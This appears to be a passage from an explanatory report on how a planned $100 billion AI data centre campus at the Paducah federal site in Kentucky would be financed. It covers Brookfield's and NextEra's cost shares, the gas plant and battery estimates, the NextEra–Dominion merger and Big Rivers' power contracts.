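The public knows where the money for one large part of the Portsmouth project is meant to come from. The department said that Paducah built on Portsmouth's "partnership model", but it announced no equivalent funding for Paducah. It called the Paducah investment "privately funded", which seems to mean that it would include no federal money. The phrase does not rule out foreign state money, such as the Kuwaiti fund's, reaching the campus through Brookfield.

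Whether it also rules out a federal loan is less clear. The Oak Ridge solicitation said the department's Loan Programs Office could lend $1 billion or more to energy projects, with no upper limit. The July announcements mention no such loan for Paducah. But in the department's release, Kentucky congressman Andy Barr thanked the energy secretary for "a long-term commitment from the federal government to back this project", though he may have meant only the lease.

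### The selection in July 2026

According to Paducah American Energy Hub, NextEra and the local utilities had answered the Request for Offers jointly with Brookfield. The Energy Department selected the group in July 2026, which moved it to the negotiation stage. That same month the department picked the engineering contractor Amentum for Savannah River and said the next step there was to negotiate a lease.

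The department has not named any rival bidders for Paducah or said how many offers it received. *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* reported "enormous interest", but that was in response to the department's April 2025 request for comments, before it asked for offers at Paducah. Holly Akers, a department official, said in a 2025 presentation, *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors*, that the department was committed to competition at all four sites. Barr said he had "personally advocated with the Secretary" for the project, but did not say whether he did so before or after the department compared the offers.

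Without the scores or the competing offers, outsiders can't judge whether Brookfield won because of its financing, its partners or its schedule. The department required a financial strategy from every applicant, so Brookfield presumably supplied one, but the announcements do not include it.

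## July 2026: the announcement and what its $100 billion covers

The Energy Department and the companies announced the Paducah project in separate press releases on 29 July 2026. The releases gave the same size for the project but different values and completion dates, and neither showed how the $100 billion would be split between buildings, computers and power plants. The sum looks too large for buildings and power alone, so it probably includes the computers. A tenant might supply its own computers, so it is unclear how much of the money Brookfield would have to raise.

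### Capacity and jobs

At full size the campus could draw up to 1.8 gigawatts, which the companies call its utility capacity. Over 1.2 gigawatts of that, the compute capacity, would be available to the computers. The companies don't explain the difference, but data centres use a good deal of power for cooling and for converting electricity to the voltages that chips need.

NextEra would build up to 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries. In their joint release, Brookfield and its partners added the two together and called them "up to 4.6 GW of dedicated generation resources", but batteries only store electricity. At full draw, the campus would use 1.8 gigawatts, leaving the gas plant at most 0.2 gigawatts to spare. The Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg wrongly describes the 1.8 gigawatts as electricity that could go to the grid.

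A week later, Sikander Rashid, Brookfield's head of AI infrastructure, told analysts that the development would support "more than 2 gigawatts of compute capacity", according to Brookfield Asset Management's *Q2 2026 Conference Call & Webcast* (2026). That is more than the campus's entire draw, so Rashid may have been thinking of the gas plant. The release's 1.2 gigawatts is the safer figure unless Brookfield is planning a larger campus than it announced.

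The department and the companies expect about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at the data centre and the power plants combined. A $100 billion investment works out to roughly $167 million for each permanent job.

### Different values and dates

| Statement | Value | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' joint release, 29 July | $100 billion | Fully constructed in 2032 |
| Energy Department release, 29 July | More than $100 billion | Construction complete in 2031 |
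| Project fact sheet, July | $100 billion | Data centre and batteries open in 2028 at the earliest, gas plant in 2032 at the earliest |
| Energy Department article, 4 August | $100 billion | Construction complete in 2031 |
| Rashid, 5 August | Up to $100 billion | Not given |

The investment was described as both "up to" and "more than" $100 billion, which can't both be right. The U.S. Department of Energy was inconsistent even within its own release, in which Congressman Andy Barr spoke of "the $100 billion private sector investment". The number looks like a rounded headline figure, and none of these statements includes a budget showing how the partners reached it. The companies called the project the largest economic investment in Kentucky's history, while the department called it one of the largest.

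The two completion dates are harder to reconcile. The department may have left out the gas plant, which would not open before 2032 according to the fact sheet from Paducah American Energy Hub, but the companies gave 2032 as the completion date for the campus itself. If lenders had advanced $70 billion by then, an extra year at the 6% used in the earlier example would add $4.2 billion of interest, although the parts of the campus already open would be earning rent.

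The final contracts are still to come, so nobody outside the group can treat the $100 billion as committed. Press coverage made the deal sound firmer than it was. Tamborrino (2026) reported in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* that the companies and the department had "signed a partnership".

Tamborrino also reports that NextEra, Big Rivers and Jackson Purchase had all joined the Ratepayer Protection Pledge the week before, when the White House expanded it. The companies had left this unclear. Tamborrino names only some of the new signatories, and Brookfield is not among those named.

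Some residents wanted more scrutiny before the work went ahead. Niemeyer (2026), in *Hyperscale data center, natural gas-fired project planned for Paducah's former nuclear plant*, quoted Erica Moore of Protect McCracken County, a local group calling for an independent environmental assessment of the data centre and the nuclear fuel projects planned nearby. George Bray, Paducah's mayor, doubted this would happen, because the federal government controls the site and it was unclear who would pay for the study or choose the firm to do it. The developers say they are carrying out their own environmental analyses.

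Bruce Flatt presented the site's history as an advantage on the earnings call of Brookfield's parent company, Brookfield Corporation, telling investors that because the land had already held large federal operations, "you need a few approvals to move forward" (*Q2 2026 Conference Call & Webcast*, 2026).

### How the campus relates to Brookfield's $100 billion programme

Flatt called Paducah "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure", which most naturally means that the campus would be an early investment in the programme. Brookfield Asset Management's November 2025 launch release, *$100 Billion Investment Program*, used the same word in a section headed "Seed Investments". Flatt could also have meant that the land was the starting point for spending $100 billion at Paducah itself. Either way, he did not say that the fund would pay for the campus.

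The fund could not pay for the project alone. Even if lenders covered three-quarters of a $100 billion project, the owners would have to provide $25 billion of equity, and the fund's target is $10 billion. Rashid also told analysts that more than half of the fund's scope would lie outside data centres, in on-site power, computing and related businesses. If the fund divided its money that way, it would have less than $5 billion for data centre buildings worldwide, though it might also buy computers for Paducah.

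Paducah's full $100 billion would not fit easily into the programme either. Brookfield's agreement with Bloom Energy had grown from $5 billion to $25 billion by August 2026. If Brookfield spent all of that and counted Paducah in full, the programme's total would reach $125 billion before Brookfield bought anything else. Part of the Paducah total would also go on power plants that NextEra would own, which Brookfield could hardly count as its own investment.

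Other Brookfield funds might pay for some of the campus. Connor Teskey, who runs the manager, said on the 5 August call that the company's AI deals "are not all going in the AI fund", and that its real estate, credit, infrastructure and energy strategies were also investing in AI. On 13 August Nick Goodman, the parent's president, said Brookfield expected to finance its AI investments largely with money from its funds and large co-investors. He said the parent might invest alongside them, but this was "not the base assumption". Goodman was speaking about AI investments in general, but his answer suggests that clients would supply most of the equity at Paducah.

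Neither Rashid nor Flatt clarified the "seed" remark in their prepared statements on the two August calls, and no analyst on the manager's call asked about it. Rashid used Paducah to illustrate the AI strategy's approach, then separately described the programme as capable of pursuing "roughly $100 billion of opportunities", without explaining how much the two overlapped. Flatt spoke of "our recent $100 billion announcement" to build an AI factory in Kentucky, which makes the entire sum sound like Brookfield's.

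Some news reports confused the size of the programme with the size of the fund. Stanciuc (2026), in *NextEra and Brookfield plan a $100bn data campus in Kentucky*, correctly describes a $100 billion programme in the body, but the subheading calls it a "$100bn AI-infrastructure fund". That figure is ten times the fund's target, and a reader could easily conclude that Brookfield already had the money for the campus. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in August that investors had so far committed $5 billion to the AI strategy.

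The Logic's *Brookfield and NextEra to build a US$100B data centre campus in Kentucky* correctly gives the fund's target as $10 billion, but it includes a third $100 billion figure, the approximate value of the assets Brookfield manages across the AI value chain. Brookfield and its clients already own those assets, so the figure does not represent money available to spend in Kentucky.

### What $100 billion would buy

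Most descriptions of the $100 billion include both the data centre and its power supply. None of the partners has published a breakdown or a cost per gigawatt. The total works out to $83 billion per gigawatt for the 1.2 gigawatts of compute capacity, or $56 billion per gigawatt for the full 1.8 gigawatts.

In an August 2025 white paper, Brookfield forecast 75 gigawatts of added capacity over ten years, with $2 trillion going to AI factories and $4 trillion to computing equipment. Since the paper counted chips separately, "AI factories" presumably meant the buildings with their electrical and cooling systems. As a rough benchmark, these forecasts imply about $27 billion per gigawatt for the buildings and $53 billion for computing equipment.

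The second figure is probably too high for the first set of computers, because ten years of spending would include replacements. Goodman said in August 2026 that GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, "can represent half of the required capital", in line with the white paper. If the first computers cost as much as the building around them, they would also cost about $27 billion per gigawatt.

For 1.2 gigawatts, that means $32 billion for buildings and another $32 billion for computers. The gas plant would add a little over $7 billion at the rate implied by the Portsmouth funding. The white paper's "power capacity" could mean either of the campus's two figures, so the table shows both.

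| What the total includes | Estimate for 1.2 gigawatts | Estimate for 1.8 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and gas plant | $39 billion | $55 billion |
| Buildings, gas plant and one set of computers | $71 billion | $103 billion |
| Buildings, gas plant and two sets of computers | $103 billion | $151 billion |

The announced $100 billion is plausible only if it includes computers. Without them, the estimates fall at least $45 billion short. Batteries and power lines would fill some of the gap, but the funding announced for the grid at Portsmouth, a much larger project, was only $4.2 billion. To reach $100 billion with buildings and a gas plant alone, the buildings would have to cost two to three times Brookfield's average.

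It is less clear whether the figure also includes later replacements for the computers. One set of computers is enough to reach $100 billion on the 1.8-gigawatt estimate, but leaves about $29 billion unexplained on the 1.2-gigawatt estimate. A second set would account for that gap, but so might some combination of batteries, interest during construction and higher prices.

Prices may well have risen since the white paper. By August 2026 Rashid was estimating that AI would need $10 trillion of investment, up from $7 trillion a year earlier. If higher costs per gigawatt explained the whole increase, one set of computers, the buildings and the gas plant for 1.2 gigawatts would cost about $99 billion. But Rashid gave no matching forecast of capacity, and the increase may instead mean that Brookfield expects more data centres.

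The timetable suggests that the $100 billion covers a single set of computers. Brookfield has said it wants customers to sign four- or five-year contracts for chips. Computers installed in 2028 would reach the end of those contracts in 2032 or 2033, about when the companies expect to finish building. If the $100 billion is the cost of completing the project, it leaves out nearly all replacements, and replacing all the computers at the same prices would cost another $32 billion to $48 billion.

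These estimates rest on worldwide averages from a company that raises money to invest in AI infrastructure, and they are a year older than the Paducah announcement. They are too rough to show whether the project's budget is realistic. But the announced total exceeds the estimated cost of the buildings by so much that, even if the estimates are far off, the gap is still evidence that the total includes computers.

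### Who would own the computers

Rashid said the development was "expected to attract up to $100 billion of private investment". That figure could include money from companies other than Brookfield and NextEra, including tenants. If a tenant supplied its own computers, the total could still be $100 billion, but Brookfield's share would be much smaller.

| | Brookfield buys the computers | Tenant brings its own |
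|---|---|---|
| Cost to Brookfield and its investors | $64 billion to $96 billion | $32 billion to $48 billion |
| Equity needed if debt covers 75% | $16 billion to $24 billion | $8 billion to $12 billion |

The second case needs about as much equity as the fund aims to raise. Brookfield would still need money from co-investors or its other funds to avoid putting most of the fund into one campus, but far less than in the first case.

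Who owns the computers also affects how much rent the campus must earn. Teskey told analysts that Brookfield does not "build on spec", meaning without contracted income, and that it aims to recover its investment with a return during the first contract. Before interest and profit, recovering $32 billion of building costs over 20 years would take $1.6 billion a year, while recovering $32 billion of computer costs over five years would take $6.4 billion a year. A tenant that rented both would have to pay at least $8 billion a year at first, so Brookfield's lenders would be relying on it to make much larger payments.

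The public documents don't identify the owner of the machines. In its answers to residents, Paducah American Energy Hub said it expected the site to "host computation" from leading American AI companies. That could mean renting space to companies that own their machines, or selling computing time on chips owned by Radiant, a Brookfield company.

Flatt's description of the campus as an AI factory also doesn't show whether the $100 billion includes chips, because Brookfield uses the term inconsistently. The white paper's estimates of the cost of AI factories excluded chips, but Goodman told analysts that chips were half the cost.

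Brookfield and NVIDIA have also signed a memorandum of understanding on a platform for financing computing equipment, which could allow someone else to own the chips. An analyst on the parent's call said the platform would mobilise about $500 billion. Goodman stressed that it was only a memorandum at that stage, and did not connect it with Paducah. If such a platform bought the computers and leased them to a tenant, their cost would no longer appear in the campus budget. Brookfield's clients could still bear some of the risk if they had invested in the platform.

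## How the cost divides between Brookfield and NextEra

NextEra's gas plant and batteries at Paducah would probably cost between $8 billion and $12 billion, or about a tenth of the announced $100 billion. Most of the rest would pay for the data centre and its computers. The partners have not said how they would divide the total, so this estimate relies on the announced costs of similar gas plants and an assumed price for batteries.

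### What the companies have disclosed

According to the Paducah American Energy Hub fact sheet, Brookfield would finance the data centre and NextEra would own the power equipment. As the owner, NextEra would normally have to raise the money for that equipment.

The July announcement had no cost breakdown, as The Energy Mag pointed out, and Brookfield's executives gave none on their two August earnings calls. NextEra held its second-quarter call days before the announcement, and its list of press releases from 12 August to 22 October includes none about final contracts for Paducah.

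NextEra did finish negotiating other projects in that time. It calls a site a "hub" when it pairs a very large electricity customer with new power plants. In October its chief executive, John Ketchum, said the company had definitive agreements for three federally backed hubs (Penrod, 2026, *NextEra Energy secures $5.7B to support federal energy 'hub' projects*). The three total 16.5 gigawatts (Jennifer L, 2026, *NextEra Energy Secures $5.7B for Federal Gas Hubs Serving AI Demand*). That matches the combined size of two hubs funded by Japan and one funded by South Korea, so Paducah is evidently not among them.

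A footnote to the $100 billion figure on Paducah American Energy Hub's web page reads "Estimated over first 20 years of the project," which complicates any split. Taken literally, the total would include spending long after construction ends in 2032, for example on replacement computers. That weakens the argument, based on the construction timetable, that the total covers only one set of computers. But the same footnote applies to the completion date and the number of construction jobs, where a 20-year estimate makes little sense, so it may be a general disclaimer.

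The footnote affects this split because NextEra would do most of its spending before 2032. If some of the $100 billion is spent later, NextEra's share of the initial construction cost would be more than a tenth. The earlier estimate for 1.2 gigawatts of buildings and one set of computers was $64 billion. Adding NextEra's $8 billion to $12 billion for power would make its share 11% to 16% of the total.

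### An estimate of NextEra's share

Three large gas projects announced in 2026, all for data centres or other large new customers, give a guide to the cost of the plant.

| Gas project | Announced cost | Capacity | Cost per kilowatt | Cost of 2 gigawatts at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encinal, Texas | $22.3 billion | 6.5 gigawatts | $3,450 | $6.9 billion |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | $33.3 billion | 9.2 gigawatts | $3,620 | $7.2 billion |
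| South Mon, Pennsylvania | $17 billion | 4.3 gigawatts | $3,950 | $7.9 billion |

The Encinal figures come from Lee (2026), *Korea, US unveil 3 investments in energy projects*. Senator Dave McCormick gave the South Mon figures in a NextEra Energy press release (2026). NextEra is a developer of both projects.

The three costs are close together, but they are announced budgets for unfinished plants. The Encinal total may include more than the plant, since the developers call the project an "energy infrastructure campus". All three plants are at least twice the size of the Paducah plant, which may cost more per kilowatt because it would spread fixed costs over less capacity.

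The batteries are harder to price. Their 2.6 gigawatts is the rate at which they could deliver electricity, but much of a battery's cost depends on how long it can sustain that rate, which the partners haven't disclosed. Two-hour batteries would store 5.2 gigawatt-hours and four-hour batteries 10.4. Four hours seems more likely, because Ketchum told analysts in July that NextEra could expand "four-hour batteries to eight hours" at its existing sites, according to VectorShift's transcript of the call.

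The project documents don't include a battery price either, so the table uses a wide assumed range of $200 to $400 per kilowatt-hour installed. Two-hour batteries tend to cost more per kilowatt-hour than four-hour ones because the cost of the inverters and grid connection is spread over fewer kilowatt-hours.

| | Two-hour batteries | Four-hour batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries at $200 per kilowatt-hour | $1.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
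| Batteries at $400 per kilowatt-hour | $2.1 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Gas plant | $6.9 billion to $7.9 billion | $6.9 billion to $7.9 billion |
| Total | $7.9 billion to $10.0 billion | $9.0 billion to $12.1 billion |
| Share of $100 billion | 8% to 10% | 9% to 12% |

The battery assumption has a limited effect on the result. Even if NextEra chose eight-hour batteries at the highest price, its total would be about $16 billion, leaving at least $84 billion for everything else, including any computers that a tenant supplies.

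NextEra's Florida utility, Florida Power & Light, can connect large new customers to one of the country's largest fleets of power plants, which Big Rivers does not have. This helps explain why Ketchum gave a much lower figure for Florida. He said that each gigawatt of these customers would initially require about $2 billion of investment, which would come to $3.6 billion for a campus the size of Paducah's.

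The estimate leaves out several costs that could be large:

- A gas pipeline, or a branch line from an existing one. Ketchum said NextEra's hubs would need more gas supply and described this as an investment opportunity for the company. The Paducah documents don't say who would build or own the connection.
- The transmission upgrades that the Energy Department says NextEra would carry out. For scale, NextEra is part of a group building two very high-voltage lines in Illinois for about $1.6 billion. Upgrades of that size at Paducah would raise the top of the estimate to just under $14 billion.
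- Land for the plants, and interest on money borrowed during construction.
- Fuel, which is a running cost and would continue for as long as the plant operated.

### Who would pay in the end

NextEra would spend the money first and recover it, plus a return for itself and its lenders, through the campus's electricity charges. If NextEra recovered its $8 billion to $12 billion in equal yearly payments over 20 years and earned 8% a year on the unrecovered balance, the campus would pay about $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a year, or $16 billion to $25 billion in total, before fuel and running costs. The 8% is an assumption, since the companies have published no rate.

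If the campus drew full power all year, the fixed payments would add roughly $50 to $80 to the price of each megawatt-hour. If it used half as much electricity but owed the same payments, the charge per megawatt-hour would double. Brookfield's investors would bear that cost unless a tenant had agreed to pay it.

NextEra may be able to charge a high price. Ketchum told analysts that returns were rising and that customers were willing to pay a premium for a company that could supply several kinds of power at one site. At Paducah, such a premium would benefit NextEra's shareholders but add to the campus's costs.

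The partners could also disagree about who pays for the gas plant's spare 0.2 gigawatts, which the fact sheet presents as a benefit to the regional grid. At the rates above, that capacity would cost about $700 million to $800 million. If the campus pays for the whole plant, Brookfield's investors and tenants would fund capacity that serves other people. NextEra would have to sell the surplus to someone else if the campus pays only for what it needs.

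### How NextEra could fund the plants

NextEra can pay for construction with its own cash and general borrowing, with project debt, or with money from partners. It will probably combine these, though it hasn't published a plan for Paducah.

The sum is large, but NextEra can comfortably afford it. Its subsidiary Florida Power & Light alone expects to invest $12 billion to $13 billion in 2026, as much as the top of the Paducah estimate. NextEra would spread the Paducah spending over about six years. If project lenders covered 70% of the cost, NextEra would need $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion of equity. NextEra as a whole reported adjusted earnings of $2.592 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NextEra 3Q* (2026), but it also has to pay for dividends and many other projects.

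NextEra would have to use its own money for early costs, such as turbine deposits, until it has a signed power contract to show project lenders. The three federally backed hubs received $5.7 billion for this early stage, or about $345 million per gigawatt. At the same rate, 2 gigawatts at Paducah would cost about $700 million.

Batteries can also earn a federal tax credit worth 30% of their cost if the builder meets wage and apprenticeship rules. Restrictions on Chinese components apply. On the estimates above, the credit would be worth about $0.3 billion to $1.2 billion, and NextEra could use it against its own taxes or sell it to another company. NextEra told analysts that it had secured domestic battery supplies through 2029, which should help it meet the component restrictions. The gas plant would not qualify for the credit.

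Governments are helping to fund NextEra's other gas hubs. Its August agreements with the US and Japanese governments fund up to 10 gigawatts in Texas and Pennsylvania, starting with $3.3 billion. The two countries would own those plants jointly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Approves NextEra Gas Expansion to Meet Rising Power Demand* (2026). South Korea is investing in the Encinal plant, which NextEra is developing with the property company Related, according to NextEra Energy's *The United States Department of Commerce and the Government of the Republic* (2026).

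State money lets a project start before it has a customer under contract. Lee reported that the developers at Encinal do not expect to finalise their power contract until 2027. It will be a "tolling" agreement, under which the customer pays the plant's owner to turn gas into electricity and usually pays for the gas too. Paducah has no announced state investor, so NextEra has more reason to wait for a firm commitment from the campus before it spends heavily.

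A federal loan is another possibility, though the partners have not announced one for Paducah. In September the Energy Department closed a loan of up to $1.9 billion to help NextEra restart Duane Arnold, a nuclear plant in Iowa.

NextEra's base plan is to secure 15 gigawatts of new generation for large customers by 2035, and the gas plant at Paducah would supply about 13% of that. The company has said it could reach 30 gigawatts or more. In July it was discussing 30 potential hubs and expected to have 40 by the end of the year.

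The three hubs with signed agreements already exceed that target if NextEra counts their full capacity, which could make Paducah less of a priority. The other hubs are also due for completion in 2032, and their early funding is paying for turbines and contractors that Paducah will need too. But a developer with that many orders may get better prices and delivery dates than a company building a single plant.

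### The Dominion takeover

NextEra is also trying to buy Dominion Energy, which mainly supplies electricity in Virginia and the Carolinas. The $66.8 billion price is more than five times the top estimate for the Paducah plants, but NextEra would not have to borrow it. Swagath (2026) reported in *NextEra-Dominion $66.8bn merger clears shareholder votes* that the deal is all-stock, so Dominion's shareholders would receive NextEra shares instead of cash.

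The takeover could still affect what NextEra pays to borrow. The combined group would take on Dominion's debts and spending plans. Together, the two companies would have large customers seeking 130 gigawatts of power, according to DiGangi (2026), in *Dominion and NextEra make final pitch on merger to Virginia regulators*. Many of those customers may never build, but serving even a tenth of that demand would take over seven times as much power as the Paducah campus. If rating agencies thought the group had too much debt, its interest costs would rise across all its businesses.

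Project debt would limit the effect on Paducah, because lenders would look mainly at the plant and its power contract. If debt financed 70% of $8 billion to $12 billion of plants, an extra percentage point of interest would cost about $55 million to $85 million a year. Who paid it would depend on whether NextEra had already fixed the price of its power.

Virginia is the main obstacle to the deal. In October the staff of the state's utility regulator recommended rejecting it as proposed, and Governor Abigail Spanberger demanded a six-year freeze on electricity rates, Marcellus Drilling News reported. A freeze would help Dominion's customers, but if the combined company's costs rose, it would have to borrow more because it could not raise prices to cover them.

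By early November the companies had accepted 101 of 117 proposed conditions as written, according to EconoTimes' *NextEra, Dominion Accept 101 Virginia Merger Conditions as Written* (2026). At the end of the month Dominion's chief executive, Bob Blue, said they had agreed to 50 of the staff's 57 conditions but would not accept a board with a majority of independent directors, DiGangi reported.

Shareholders of both companies have approved the deal, and the US Justice Department ended its antitrust review in November, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Ends Antitrust Review of $66.8 Billion NextEra Deal* (2026). The deal still needs federal and state approvals, and NextEra expects to complete it in the second half of 2027.

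That is shortly before the first batteries at Paducah could start operating, so NextEra might be arranging construction loans and absorbing Dominion at the same time. But it announced the takeover in May, two months before Paducah, and nothing in the project documents makes one deal depend on the other.

### If one partner is late or withdraws

Brookfield has more to lose from a delay than NextEra, because the buildings and computers would cost several times as much as the power plants. Interest would build up while they stood idle, and if the computers last five years, each idle year would use up a fifth of their working life.

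The published schedule already exposes Brookfield to this risk, because the data centre's earliest opening date is four years before the gas plant's. The joint release promises that "new supply" will meet the campus's growing needs as NextEra adds equipment in stages. But the only new equipment on the fact sheet's schedule for those four years is batteries, and even four-hour batteries could run the full campus for less than six hours.

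The grid would therefore have to supply the early phases. If NextEra finished the line upgrades late, Brookfield might be able to open only part of the site.

Brookfield can reduce this risk by building in phases and ordering computers only when it has a firm date for power. It also has an alternative supplier in Bloom Energy, under an agreement that covers fuel cells that generate electricity on site. If NextEra withdrew, though, Brookfield would probably need the department's consent to replace it, because the department chose NextEra to build and own the power supply.

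NextEra's exposure depends on when Brookfield drops out. If Brookfield drops out early, NextEra could redirect most of its equipment. It is discussing dozens of other hubs that could use the turbines, and its pipeline of possible battery projects exceeds 110 gigawatts. It would lose money on design, permits and site work, but probably not most of its deposits.

If Brookfield abandoned the campus after the gas plant was finished, NextEra would have to sell the power to utilities or traders elsewhere in the region, because the plant can't be moved and Big Rivers is too small to absorb 2 gigawatts. NextEra might do reasonably well. When it renewed contracts for some of its existing renewable projects in 2026, prices averaged about $20 per megawatt-hour more than before. But many data centre developers were looking for power then. If Brookfield had left because demand for AI computing had collapsed,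 electricity prices might well have fallen too.

Mismatched contract lengths create another risk. NextEra's renewed contracts average about 15 years, and the company would presumably want at least as long for a new plant. If Brookfield rents out computers on the four- or five-year contracts it seeks, it could still owe NextEra ten years of payments when its first customers leave. A long lease to a tenant that brings its own computers would largely remove this risk.

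### What the final contracts have to settle

The partners can share these risks in many ways, and the public documents leave nearly all the choices open. The most important terms for investors would be:

- Construction costs. NextEra could promise power at a fixed price and absorb any overrun, or pass its actual costs on to the campus. Ketchum has said that NextEra would not accept the risk of cost overruns on new nuclear plants, but gas plants are more familiar, and the company has not stated its position for Paducah.
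- Delays. Brookfield will want compensation if power arrives late. NextEra will want payments to begin on an agreed date even if the data centre is not ready. Compensation for late power is unlikely to cover all of Brookfield's losses, since one bad year on the campus could cost more than NextEra would earn from the plants.
- Cancellation. A termination payment could cover whatever NextEra had not yet recovered. Early on that might be a few hundred million dollars, but it could exceed $10 billion once the plants were complete.
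- Guarantees. A promise to pay is worth little if it comes from a new company whose only asset is an empty data centre. NextEra's lenders may therefore ask for a bank guarantee or the backing of a Brookfield parent company, and Brookfield's may ask for similar support from NextEra.
- Shared equipment. The contracts need to say who pays for the pipeline, the line upgrades and the spare generating capacity, and who benefits from the battery tax credit.

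NextEra's other hubs give some idea of how long this could take. President Trump had approved the Texas and Pennsylvania projects by 20 March 2026, and NextEra announced the signed agreements on 12 August, nearly five months later. Ketchum said that dealing with two governments had slowed the talks. Paducah involves only one national government, but it also depends on a federal lease, two cooperatives and a state regulator, and it needs a tenant before lenders commit much money.

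## August to December 2026: the power contract and local taxes

The Paducah partners do not appear to have filed a power contract with the Commission by early December 2026, and the campus needs one before it can buy electricity. The best guide to its likely terms is a contract that Big Rivers, the wholesale cooperative, made in March 2026 with TeraWulf, a data centre developer. The Commission approved that contract in August. The comparison is imperfect because TeraWulf's power comes from the regional market, while NextEra has to build new plants for Paducah.

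### From NextEra's plants to the campus

Big Rivers would buy power from NextEra and sell it to the campus through Jackson Purchase. The terms of its deal with NextEra are not public, but they matter to local households because a small cooperative would be the intermediary between a very large seller and a very large buyer.

Big Rivers and its three member cooperatives serve more than 120,000 homes, businesses and farms, according to Big Rivers' *Media Kit 2026* (2026). Big Rivers owns 936 megawatts of generation, about half of the 1,800 megawatts the campus could draw, so its own plants could not supply the campus at full load even if they served no other customers. The 1,114 megawatts in the partners' release evidently includes power that Big Rivers buys from others, such as federal hydropower.

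If Big Rivers promised NextEra $1 billion a year, the middle of the earlier estimate for the plants' fixed cost, and the campus then stopped paying, covering the bill would take more than $8,000 a year from each of about 121,000 customers. Big Rivers could not collect that much, so its promise would give NextEra's lenders little security. The lenders would need Brookfield or a tenant to make a commitment that both cooperatives passed on in full.

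In mid-August, Big Rivers listed its open filings with the Commission on its *Regulatory Affairs & Compliance* page. The list included a new fuel charge and a tariff for attaching equipment to utility poles, but no Paducah contract. There is no sign that Big Rivers filed one later.

The TeraWulf case suggests how long approval might take. Big Rivers filed that contract on 14 April, and the Commission approved it on 21 August, a little over four months later and ahead of its own deadline of 13 October. At the same pace, a Paducah contract filed in January 2027 would be approved in May, or in July if the Commission took the full six months. The longer timeline seems more likely because Paducah's contract would be almost four times as large and would involve new power plants.

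Even with the Commission's approval, the TeraWulf contract could not take effect until two other bodies had also approved it, unless all the parties waived that condition. Those bodies are MISO, which runs the regional grid and its wholesale power markets, and the federal Rural Utilities Service, which lends to rural cooperatives.

### Who would supply the campus before 2032

The schedule from Paducah American Energy Hub leaves about four years between the data centre's earliest opening, in 2028, and the gas plant's. Batteries can't fill that gap because they store electricity but don't generate it. At full draw the campus would use about 43 gigawatt-hours a day, and four-hour batteries of the planned size would hold about 10. Other sources would still have to generate all 43, plus the small amount lost in the batteries.

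The batteries could charge overnight, when power is usually cheap, and power the campus during the few hours when regional demand peaks. But they could not increase the total energy that the power lines bring in. If the existing lines carried 500 megawatts, as the Energy Department's estimate suggests, they could deliver 12 gigawatt-hours a day. That would run the campus at little more than a quarter of its full capacity until NextEra upgraded the lines.

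The most likely source of power for those years is the MISO market, with Big Rivers buying on the campus's behalf. Big Rivers already does this for large industrial customers, including Block Mining, a bitcoin mining company that buys its power through Jackson Purchase. The Commission accepted the Block Mining contract in February, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Filing No. TFS2026-00037* (2026). Both Paducah cooperatives have therefore used this arrangement, though for a much smaller customer.

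NextEra was also preparing for demand in 2028 before the Energy Department selected it. It wanted a battery project called Tradewater to enter MISO's fast-track study for new power sources, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *PSC Staff Opinion 2026-002* (2026), dated 12 May. The project was meant to serve data centres expected in MISO's 2028/2029 planning year, which begins in June 2028. The opinion cites the Energy Department's offer at Paducah and describes the batteries as one part of a NextEra portfolio with gas as its "backbone".

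Power bought from MISO comes from whichever plants are running across the region, including coal plants. Kentucky Power, a utility in eastern Kentucky, faces a similar wait and has already turned to coal. It wants to build a gas plant by 2031 for TeraWulf's other Kentucky site, the Muskie Data Campus (Tate, 2026, *Kentucky Power to ask state regulator to approve new gas plant*). In November it agreed to buy capacity for two years from two 71-year-old coal plants in Ohio and Indiana (Tate, 2026, *A Kentucky data center's backstop to meet energy needs*). Capacity is a commitment that a plant will be available when the grid needs it.

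According to Big Rivers' filing, TeraWulf expects its project to generate about $14.5 million a year in state sales tax, depending on MISO prices. At Kentucky's 6% tax rate, that implies a bill of roughly $240 million a year for power bought at market prices. This works out to $64 per megawatt-hour if the data centre runs at 90% of its maximum load, the level used in the contract's sample invoice. Scaled up to 1,800 megawatts, the bill would be about $900 million a year.

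Power from NextEra's plants would probably cost the campus more than TeraWulf's $64 per megawatt-hour. The earlier estimate put the plants' fixed cost at $50 to $80 before fuel, while TeraWulf's figure appears to include everything. A campus this size would probably raise market prices if it bought all its power on the market, so $64 is a low estimate for Paducah. Still, Brookfield and its tenants would probably pay extra for their own supply to be more certain of price and delivery.

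They would have neither until the gas plant opened. MISO sets capacity prices by auction for each planning year, and energy prices change by the hour. At full draw, every extra $10 per megawatt-hour would cost the campus about $158 million a year. Brookfield could pass this cost on to a tenant, but a tenant that accepted open-ended power costs would probably want a lower rent.

Brookfield could also generate power on the site with Bloom Energy's fuel cells. The TeraWulf contract allows on-site generation only if Big Rivers consents and the parties first negotiate changes to the contract. If Brookfield wants this option at Paducah, it would do better to write it into the power contract from the start.

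### What TeraWulf agreed to

TeraWulf is building its Justified Data Campus at a closed aluminium smelter in Hancock County. Anthropic has signed a 20-year agreement to be the main user, according to the public radio station WEKU (2026). The smelter's 482-megawatt grid connection is still in place, so TeraWulf avoids much of the work that NextEra would have to do at Paducah.

Big Rivers' *Agreement for Electric Service* (2026) contains the main terms. Kenergy is the local cooperative, as Jackson Purchase would be at Paducah.

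| Term | What the contract provides |
|---|---|
| Supply | Big Rivers buys energy and capacity from MISO and charges TeraWulf what they cost. TeraWulf has no claim on Big Rivers' own plants. |
| Fixed charges | TeraWulf pays extra monthly charges to both cooperatives, plus transmission, on at least 482 megawatts. The public copy hides the amounts. |
| New equipment | TeraWulf deposits the estimated cost of any grid upgrades in advance and pays the difference if they cost more. |
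| Collateral for capacity | TeraWulf prepays for each planning year's capacity or provides security for the full cost. |
| Collateral for other bills | TeraWulf provides security worth twice the highest expected monthly bill. |
| Emergencies | Big Rivers can cut TeraWulf's supply before that of ordinary customers. |
| Length | 15 years from completion, then renewals of five years at a time. |

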